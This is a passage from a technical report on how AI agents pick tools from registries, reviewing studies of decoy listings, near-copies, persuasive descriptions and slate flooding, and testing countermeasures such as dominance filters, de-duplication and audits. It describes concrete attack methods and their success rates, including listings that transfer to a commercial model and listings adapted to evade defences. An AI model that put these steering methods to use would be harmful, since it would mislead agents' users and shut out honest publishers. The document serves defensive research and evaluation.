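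Capture must also explain much of the damage from near-copies, because adding one at a time lowered the bound to 0.47, even though a single near-copy can displace only the tool in tenth place. On a second collection of tools, extending the slate from five places to fifteen raised the bound for near-copies from 0.08 to 0.28, because displacing the right tool became harder, but the bound for persuasive listings fell slightly, from 0.23 to 0.17.

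These results overstate what a truthful outsider could do, because an agent that reads only descriptions can't detect that the added listings have no working program behind them. If a near-copy worked as described, choosing it wouldn't harm the user, although the original publisher would lose the request.

Yeon and colleagues blame the failures mainly on superficial signs of credibility, such as labels suggesting official approval, rather than on poor understanding of the tools. They point out that agents mostly coped with tools meant for a related task. But according to their settings, those tools had the same kinds of labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. When they removed the labels and the copied input formats from the persuasive listings, the bound rose only from 0.20 to 0.33. The persuasive descriptions probably caused many of the failures.

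*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests the effect of wording more directly by changing a tool's description without adding any tools. Praise that made no checkable claim led one model to choose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the request 51% of the time, up from 16%. Such praise never increased choices of a tool that covered the wrong area. An agent may therefore reject a tool for one kind of shortcoming and overlook another, even when the listing states both. If it misses a numerical shortfall, it may choose a decoy instead of rejecting it.

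Listings developed against one model also worked on others. Yeon and colleagues tested listings written against each of the small models, unchanged, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. The bounds were between 0.40 and 0.55. These attacks were weaker than those that adapted to the model, but an outsider could carry them out without access to the agent.

### Filling the slate

Displacement is easier to see when the added tools can outnumber the places on the slate. *ToolFlood* used slates of five and a collection of 11,759 tools, and aimed its added tools at one kind of request at a time, such as a particular sort of lookup. It added tools until they covered all the sample requests, which took 145 on average, or about 1.2% of the collection. On new requests of the same kind, the added tools filled all five places 91% of the time. The agent chose one of them in 95% to 96% of cases, depending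 on the model.

Smaller floods also worked. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Added listings | All five places taken | Agent chose an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 64% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% |
| 15 | 71% | 86% |
| 25 | 81% | 93% |

The difference between the columns gives a minimum for capture. With five added listings, in at least 33% of cases the agent chose an added tool while at least one original tool was still on the slate. With 25, that minimum fell to 12%, because the original tools were usually all missing from the slate.

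Relevance mattered more than the number of listings. Two hundred listings not aimed at any particular request never filled a slate in the large collection, and the agent chose one of them at most 1% of the time. Flooding was also less effective when the slate was longer than the attackers expected. Listings designed for slates of five filled 82% of those slates but only 52% of slates with ten places.

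The listings in this experiment had no working tools behind them, but truthful listings can also displace a tool. If a company truthfully listed five versions of Swift, each suited to slightly different recordings, they might fill a slate of five and keep Precise out. The company would then get the request whichever version the agent chose.

A retrieval step can also leave out the right tool without outside interference. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 simulated office tasks with a collection of 100 tools. The models completed 83% of the tasks when given every tool, 72% when given only the ten whose descriptions shared the most words with the task, and 61% when given only the top five. Many tasks needed several tools in sequence, and word overlap was a poor guide to which one came next.

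When Suresh Babu and Iyer showed the models only the next tool they needed, success rose to 99%, which is unsurprising because their filter had already removed every other tool. The difference between models that saw all 100 tools is more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them. The 99 tools a model doesn't need at a given step may therefore cause little trouble for a capable model, provided that their descriptions are honest.

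### Tools and options that resemble the right one

Similar tools are harder to reject than unrelated ones. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 requests whose details a model had to recover from earlier conversations. The researchers offered the one correct tool for each request either alone or with one or four distractors, which they chose at random or for their similarity to the correct tool. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model selected the correct tool.

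| Distractors | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| One | 95.5 | 78.0 |
| Four | 93.5 | 69.75 |

Random distractors made almost no difference, so a longer menu isn't a problem in itself. Most of the lost choices probably went to the similar distractors. Displacement can't explain the drop, because the correct tool was on every menu. However, the researchers don't report what the model selected instead, and it failed to select the correct tool 5.5% of the time even when that was the only tool on the menu.

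The later distractors lowered accuracy less than the first. If the first one took all the choices that the correct tool lost, Luce's formula gives it about 21% of the correct tool's strength. Four distractors that strong would have cut accuracy to about 51%, but it stayed near 70%, perhaps because the researchers added the most similar tool first, and perhaps because the model found some requests easy whatever else was on the menu. Neither explanation requires the distractors to have changed how the model compared other tools.

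Capture also explains the results of the November 2026 test in *Antares-Smaug*, in which Laya, the small model that sorts messages, sometimes picked a copy of the correct option. The researchers also tried two other kinds of added option, one at a time. The table shows how often Laya chose each kind for messages it had previously sorted correctly.

| What the added option's description did | Released version | Fine-tuned version |
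|---|---|---|
| Claimed to fit every message | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| Repeated the start of the message | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Repeated the correct option's description | 18.7% | 11.6% |

The fine-tuned version chose the added options less often, and it was also more accurate without them. If only descriptions mattered, two options with identical descriptions would each get half the choices, but the copy got less than a fifth. Laya seems to rely heavily on an option's name, which would also explain why it mostly ignored instructions hidden in descriptions.

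Laya's results are weak evidence of how tool-using agents behave, because the model has 421 million parameters, produces no text and cannot reason about its options before choosing. Capture rates also depend on how hard the attackers try. In LLMCert-T, a language model wrote persuasive listings for each request, and these captured far more choices than the fixed additions did here.

### Uneven choice among equivalent tools

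Agents often favour one tool over another that does the same job, even when nobody has added a tool. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real tools. Every tool in a group could answer the same requests, such as finding the coordinates of an address. They wrote 100 requests for each group and repeated each request five times so that every tool appeared first once.

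Unevenness here is the share of choices that would have to move to give all five tools an equal 20%. If one tool gets 60% and the others 10% each, 40% of choices would have to move. The table gives this figure for tools and for places in the list, averaged over the ten groups.

| Model | Uneven by tool | Uneven by place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% |
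| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.0% | 33.6% |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 50.4% |

Models generally relied more on position in groups where they had no strong favourite. An outsider would probably also find it easiest to steer the choice between two tools in those groups, since decoys work best on an undecided chooser. Most of the models had similar favourites. If they also react similarly to added tools, a publisher could test a listing on one model and expect it to work on several others.

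It is not clear why models choose some tools more often than others. Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor, but seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model. Familiarity plays some part. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 3.5 million tokens of text about one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A publisher whose documentation appears often enough in training data might therefore gain an advantage without changing any menu.

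Blankenstein and colleagues did change the menu in one small experiment. They took a group of five tools for detecting the sentiment of a text and showed Qwen 3 235B only two, three or four of them. How unevenly the model chose among the tools depended strongly on which ones they left in, particularly when they showed only two. They conclude that which tools are on the menu matters more than how many there are.

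An agent with fixed values would show the same pattern, so it isn't evidence of menu dependence in the sense of this report. Suppose the agent assigns the five tools fixed values of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Luce's formula gives a 67/33 split when the menu has only the two highest-valued tools and a 50/50 split when it has only the two lowest. The split is more uneven on one menu than the other, even though the odds between any two tools never change. To test for menu dependence, the researchers would have to compare the odds between the same two tools on different menus. They don't report that comparison, though the choices they recorded should allow it.

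### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether adding a dominated tool raises another tool's share of selections. The studies in this section measured other things, so their results can't show whether it does.

| Study | Main route | Why it can't show a context effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yeon and colleagues | Capture and displacement | Records only whether the chosen tool was suitable |
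| *ToolFlood* | Displacement, with some capture | Counts only choices of added tools |
| Shen and colleagues | Probably capture | Each request has only one correct tool |
| *Antares-Smaug* | Capture | Counts only choices of the added option |
| Blankenstein and colleagues | None, since nobody added a tool | Reports unevenness, not the odds between two tools |

Benchmark design is part of the reason. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) notes that most tests of tool selection include one correct candidate and measure how often the model finds it. Such a test can reveal capture, because choosing an added tool counts as an error. A decoy test, however, needs two good tools and a request for which neither is clearly better.

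Experimenters could use the transcription example as a template. They would have the agent choose between Precise, which gets 95% of the words right in four minutes, and Swift, which gets 88% right in one minute. They would then see whether its choices change when they add each of the following tools.

| Added tool | Words right | Time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy for Swift | 85% | 2 minutes | Swift only |
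| Decoy for Precise | 90% | 6 minutes | Precise only |
| Control | 80% | 8 minutes | Both |

Valkanova and Yordanov used the same three kinds of addition in their hiring tests. The control would show the effect of a longer menu alone. If adding Swift's decoy raises Swift's share above its two-tool level, the agent has violated regularity. If adding Precise's decoy has the opposite effect, the cause is unlikely to be a general tendency to favour one tool on longer menus.

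All the added tools would need to work, and their descriptions would need to be as plain as the others, so that persuasive wording couldn't affect the result. The experimenters would also have to list the tools in every order, because position could otherwise hide the effect completely. In an exploratory test in *Advertising to Agents*, the first of several identical listings had a share of choices about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude favoured the second.

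An experimenter would need about 1,600 independent choices on each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. Detecting a rise of two points would take about 9,800. Repeating one request thousands of times would give a precise answer for that request alone, so the experiment should include many requests and many pairs of tools.

Experimenters would do best to start with slates they fill by hand, because displacement is then impossible. They could next add the same tools to a full collection and let the retrieval step choose the slate. Suppose the agent initially chooses Swift 50% of the time, and adding Swift's decoy makes the retrieval step drop Precise on 10% of requests. The agent now chooses Swift on 95% of those requests and 52% of the rest. Swift's overall share rises by 6.3 percentage points, 4.5 from displacement and 1.8 from the decoy effect. This calculation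 assumes that Swift started at 50% in both groups of requests. Experimenters would have to check this, because the requests on which Precise drops out may be the ones that suited Swift anyway.

The format of the listings could also matter. *Advertising to Agents* recommends that registries show each tool's capabilities and limits in separate fields rather than in the publisher's own prose, which should help agents reject tools that can't do the job. But in people, decoys worked best when menus described every option in numbers, so clearer listings might also make an honest decoy more effective. Running the experiment with both formats would show whether agents respond as people do.

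## Tests of countermeasures

In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring tests, explaining decoys to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not protect the models from them. The countermeasures below rely less on the model's judgment, because they change which options it sees, how it scores them, or what its developers train it to do. Most published tests of these countermeasures used fake tools, paraphrases or irrelevant labels, so the results apply only partly to truthful decoys.

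### Scoring options one at a time

A model can't compare an option with a decoy if the two are never presented together. Rajput and colleagues tested this countermeasure on Jev by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label instead of listing the labels together. Whatever they added, the log-odds between the original labels' scores typically moved by no more than 0.02 nats, compared with 0.20 to 0.52 nats when one label was added to a list.

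However, taking the label with the highest "yes" score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than 2 points. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. The gap remains even if every tie between scores counts as correct. Reading the labels together makes Jev's odds unstable, but it probably also helps Jev tell similar labels apart, which may make it more accurate.

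Rajput and colleagues therefore recommend using the list to pick an answer and the separate questions to get scores that are comparable across menus. An agent that buys automatically when a score exceeds a fixed threshold needs these comparable scores. But a yes-or-no question is too coarse for choosing between Precise and Swift, because both tools can transcribe the recording. The score would have to reflect how the user trades accuracy against speed.

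Separate scoring also doesn't stop clones from diluting the other options' shares. Suppose an agent scores Swift and Precise at 1 each and picks tools in proportion to their scores. If a copy of Precise is added, it also scores 1, so Swift's share falls from a half to a third and the two versions of Precise get the other two thirds. The odds between Swift and the original Precise are still even, as Luce's axiom requires. Kev-4B, which scores options separately, came close to this pattern. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the log-odds of the correct label against the two wrong ones combined by 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for a perfect copy under Luce's formula.

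Always choosing the option with the highest score prevents this dilution if identical descriptions always get identical scores. But if each score contains its own random error, the copy gives Precise's publisher a second chance to get the highest score.

### Removing dominated options

A program can compare every pair of options and delete any option that another dominates. If the program has data on all the attributes that matter, adding a decoy doesn't change its output. The program deletes the decoy because the target dominates it, and the decoy causes no other deletions because the target also dominates everything the decoy dominates. If the agent then sees the remaining options in the same order and with the same labels as it would have without the decoy, its choice probabilities can't change. This protects even an agent that rescales each attribute to its range on the menu. The computation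 is trivial, since ten options make only 45 pairs.

None of the studies covered here tests such a filter on an AI agent, but some of its weaknesses follow from the definition of dominance. Suppose Lag accepts one obscure audio format that Swift doesn't. If the filter counts formats as an attribute, Swift no longer dominates Lag, and the decoy stays on the menu. The developer could have the filter compare only the attributes that the user has said matter, or ignore small disadvantages.

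Ignoring small disadvantages can create a new way to steer the agent. For example, the program might delete a tool whenever another is at least a minute faster and no more than two points less accurate.

| Tool | Words right | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4 minutes |
| B | 91% | 2 minutes |
| Added tool | 93% | 3 minutes |

When the menu has only A and B, both survive because B is four points less accurate than A. The added tool eliminates A, and B eliminates the added tool, so only B is left. B's publisher has removed a competitor by adding a tool that the agent never uses. The program can avoid this by allowing only surviving tools to eliminate others, so that B eliminates the added tool and A stays.

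Hidden attributes can make the filter delete a useful option or keep a decoy. If the registry has no field for privacy, the filter deletes Lag even for a user who would choose it because it keeps recordings on the user's own machine. If Lag's publisher leaves out its speed, the filter can't establish that Swift is faster, so the decoy survives. Treating missing figures as the worst possible would remove that decoy, but it would also penalise honest publishers who haven't measured everything.

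False figures are more dangerous with the filter than without it. If a tool falsely claims to get 96% of the words right in three minutes, an agent without the filter might still choose Precise, but the filter would delete Precise. An offline tool with truthful figures can also cause the filter to delete Swift if it is better than Swift on every attribute, so the program should remove unavailable options before it checks for dominance.

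The filter also can't restore an option that the retrieval step has dropped. If Lag takes Precise's place on a slate of ten, deleting Lag leaves nine tools, and Precise is still missing. Removing dominated tools from the whole collection before retrieval would solve this, but it requires comparable figures for every tool and a reliable way to tell which tools do the same job.

### Removing near-duplicates

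A dominance filter does not remove exact copies, because neither copy is better than the other. Rajput and colleagues advise removing near-duplicates, since a paraphrase takes probability mainly from the option it copies.

Text similarity is a poor guide to which duplicate to delete. The descriptions of Swift and Lag might be identical except for their numbers, and a program that compared only the wording could keep Lag and delete Swift. The program should choose between them by their figures. If the figures are equal too, keeping the older listing stops a copier from displacing the original.

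Different companies may also offer the same service, as in the groups of five equivalent tools that Blankenstein and colleagues collected. Deleting four of the five would prevent clones from crowding the menu but would also shut out four honest companies. Removing only duplicates from the same publisher avoids this, though a publisher could get around the rule by opening more accounts.

### The five defences tested in LLMCert-T

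Yeon and colleagues tested five defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Their *defended retriever* de-duplicates by merging near-identical tools, and also replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. An *anomaly monitor* flags suspicious phrases such as "WARNING" or a famous company's endorsement. *StruQ* separates trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, and *SecAlign* trains the model to resist injected instructions. A *perplexity filter* rejects descriptions that are unusually predictable or unpredictable to another language model.

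The table gives upper bounds on the agent's ten-round pass rate, first for listings written without regard to the defence and then for listings adapted to it.

| Defence | Persuasive listings | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Defended retriever | 0.22, then 0.19 | 0.45, then 0.24 |
| Anomaly monitor | 0.26, then 0.21 | 0.24, then 0.22 |
| StruQ | 0.24, then 0.21 | 0.27, then 0.22 |
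| SecAlign | 0.30, then 0.24 | 0.33, then 0.27 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.39, then 0.24 |

The bound was 0.81 without any added listings, and no defence came close to restoring it. Differences of up to about three points could be due to chance, so most of the defences had no clear benefit against persuasive listings that adapted to them.

The anomaly monitor did better against listings that can be detected from their wording. It raised the bound from 0.65 to 0.82 for tools that request too much access, and from 0.73 to 0.88 for tools written to make the agent refuse. But Lag's description contains no instructions, boasts or odd phrasing, so a truthful decoy would probably pass all of these defences except perhaps de-duplication.

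Letting the agent try again also helped. In the one-round test with persuasive listings, the bound rose from 0.50 to 0.63 when the agent could retry once without the failed tool, and to 0.70 with two retries and a record of what had gone wrong. The test used simulated error messages. Retries help only when a bad choice visibly fails, and an agent that picks Swift because of Lag gets a working transcript with no sign that anything influenced it.

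Using several agents instead of one gave mixed results. With persuasive listings, the bound was 0.20 for a single agent and between 0.08 and 0.37 for teams of four, depending on the coordinating software and how the agents communicated.

### Drawing at random from suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues had a program make the final choice instead of the model. A small model, Qwen 3 14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and the program then picks one of them at random with equal probability. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced unevenness between tools from 34% to 11% and between list positions from 42% to 8%.

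In a check of the first step on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, 99.6% of the tools Qwen kept were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. It did worst when exactly two tools were suitable, the situation a decoy exploits. It kept both in only 54% of those cases and kept one on average in the rest, so there was often no choice left to randomize. If Qwen tends to leave out tools with certain kinds of description, the final choices will still be biased.

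The researchers didn't test what happens when someone adds a tool. A random draw would stop Lag from making Swift look better, but Lag can do the job, so it would be in the draw too. Swift and Precise would each drop from half of requests to a third, and the user would get Lag, a dominated tool, on the remaining third. If Swift and Lag had the same publisher, that publisher's share would rise from a half to two thirds. With nine tools in the draw against Precise, the publisher would get 90% of requests.

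Removing dominated tools, then drawing a publisher at random and one of its tools at random, would fix both problems. The draw would still not account for how well each remaining tool suits the user. This matters little when the tools are equivalent, as they were in this study, but more when one is clearly better.

### Showing only the tools a task needs

In the filter that Suresh Babu and Iyer tested, every tool has a *contract* stating what information it needs and what it produces. A program finds the shortest chain of tools that leads from the information the agent has to the result the user wants, and shows the model only the next tool in that chain. If the user wants to move a dentist's appointment, for example, the program first shows a calendar search, which finds the appointment's ID, and then a tool that updates the appointment. Compared with showing all 100 tools, this reduced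 the average amount of text per task by about 90% and raised the success rate.

Showing agents only the tools whose inputs were available worked much less well. Agents completed 65% of the tasks, compared with 83% when they saw every tool, because many usable tools did nothing to advance the task.

The contracts don't help choose between tools that do the same job. Swift, Precise and Lag all turn a recording into a transcript, so their contracts would be identical. The published algorithm keeps the first such tool it tries and skips the others because they lead to the same result. If Lag came first in the library, it would get every request. The method can also account for each tool's cost, which could favour better tools, but the main experiments treated all costs as equal.

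Contracts also have to be accurate. If a tool's contract falsely stated that it produces the finished result in one step, the filter would choose that tool because it makes a shorter chain than several accurately described tools.

### Training a model towards fixed values

An agent with fixed values can't react to a dominated option, so a developer might try to train fixed values into a model. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a formula that rewards return and penalises risk. They set two targets, one risk-averse and one almost indifferent to risk. For each, they trained one version on the formula alone and another that also learned to keep its choice odds stable when a dominated portfolio was added to the menu.

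The table converts the IIA scores into approximate shifts in the same way as the earlier comparison of twelve models.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | IIA score | Shift in nats | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Risk-averse, formula only | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Nearly risk-neutral, formula only | 0.36 | 1.53 | 2.1 |
| Risk-averse, with stability training | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
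| Nearly risk-neutral, with stability training | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Training on the formula alone made the IIA score worse. Even with stability training, only the nearly risk-neutral version scored higher than the original model. But the original scored well largely because its preferences were weak. Relative to the strength of their preferences, all four trained versions were more stable than the original.

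The stability training used three-option menus in all six orders. It penalised the model when its odds of choosing one of the two better portfolios over the other differed from the formula, or from its own odds on the matching two-option menu. The two nearly risk-neutral versions also differed in other training settings, so stability training may not explain the whole difference between them.

This method needs access to the model's weights and a formula that suits the user. As a side effect, the risk-averse version's preferences formed a cycle in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios. Buchanan and Foster again used only third portfolios that both of the other portfolios dominated, so the protection might not extend to a decoy that only one of them dominates.

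*ASTRA* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, adds irrelevant tools to the training menus. This might teach an agent to ignore tools meant for other jobs, but it might not teach the agent to avoid Lag, which does the same job as Swift.

When the attributes are numbers, the agent can get fixed values more simply by asking the user for a trade-off and leaving the arithmetic to a program. If one percentage point of accuracy is worth 30 seconds, Precise's seven-point advantage is worth three and a half minutes. That is more than the three minutes Swift saves, so the agent picks Precise whether or not Lag is on the menu. The drawback is an extra question, which users may find hard to answer.

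### Auditing an agent

A developer can test for decoy effects without knowing how the agent chooses. The experiment proposed above for Swift and Precise works for any two options that the agent picks about equally often. The developer presents the pair alone, with a decoy for each option in turn, and with a third option that both dominate. Each menu is shown in every possible order, equally often.

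Each menu needs about 1,570 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the 5% significance level. Using 1,572 runs per menu gives 262 for each of the six orders of a three-option menu, and a total of 6,288 for all four menus.

A first test can use fewer runs by comparing the two decoy menus with each other. If each decoy moves the choice by five percentage points, the first option gets 55% on one menu and 45% on the other, and about 390 runs per menu are enough to detect the difference. This comparison can't show a violation of regularity, because that also requires runs with the pair alone.

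The auditor should use the same set of requests on every menu, so that differences between requests aren't mistaken for effects of the decoy. The auditor should also check the results for each position as well as the average, since an added option often has more influence at the top of the list. Testing twenty pairs at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average if decoys have no effect, so any positive result should be confirmed with a second set of runs.

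Such audits can be cheap. Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for their 299,463 calls to Jev, although agents that reason at length cost far more per run. Yeon and colleagues suggest rerunning only the retrieval step on a fixed set of requests after each change to a registry, and repeating the full test only if the slates have changed a lot or suitable tools have often dropped out. This should catch displacement, but a single decoy might change only one place on each slate and never trigger the full test.

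### Listing fees and publisher limits

Registries and shops could also make decoys harder or more expensive to add. The closest evidence comes from Yeon and colleagues, who varied the number of misleading listings shown at once. With persuasive listings, the bound was 0.39 for one listing, 0.20 for five and 0.09 for ten. Limiting the number of listings per publisher would therefore reduce the damage from fake tools, but even one listing does a lot of damage. An honest decoy may also need only one listing. Limits would help more against agents that count how many rivals each option beats, because steering them can take several decoys.

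None of these studies tested listing fees, but a flat fee could drive out small honest tools before it deterred decoys. Suppose Swift's publisher earns one cent per request, and each month there are 100,000 requests on which the agent is undecided between Swift and Precise. A decoy that raises Swift's share from 50% to 55% brings in 5,000 more requests, worth $50. The monthly fee would have to exceed $50 to deter the publisher, which is more than the $30 that a small honest tool would earn from 3,000 requests at the same rate.

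Grouping tools by publisher might work better. A registry could show one entry per publisher for each kind of job. The agent would first choose between the publishers of Swift and Precise, and would see Lag only after choosing Swift's publisher. A publisher with two very different tools for the same job would get only one place on the menu, and the registry would have to verify identities to stop publishers from opening extra accounts. Grouping is also untested, as is a registry that admits only trusted publishers, which Yeon and colleagues describe as a possible use of their test.

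A registry or shop that can see agents' choices could also run the audit on real requests. It could look for listings that agents often see but almost never choose, hide each one from a random half of requests, and check whether another product from the same seller is chosen less often when the listing is hidden. Low use alone wouldn't justify removing a listing, because new and specialised tools are also rarely chosen.
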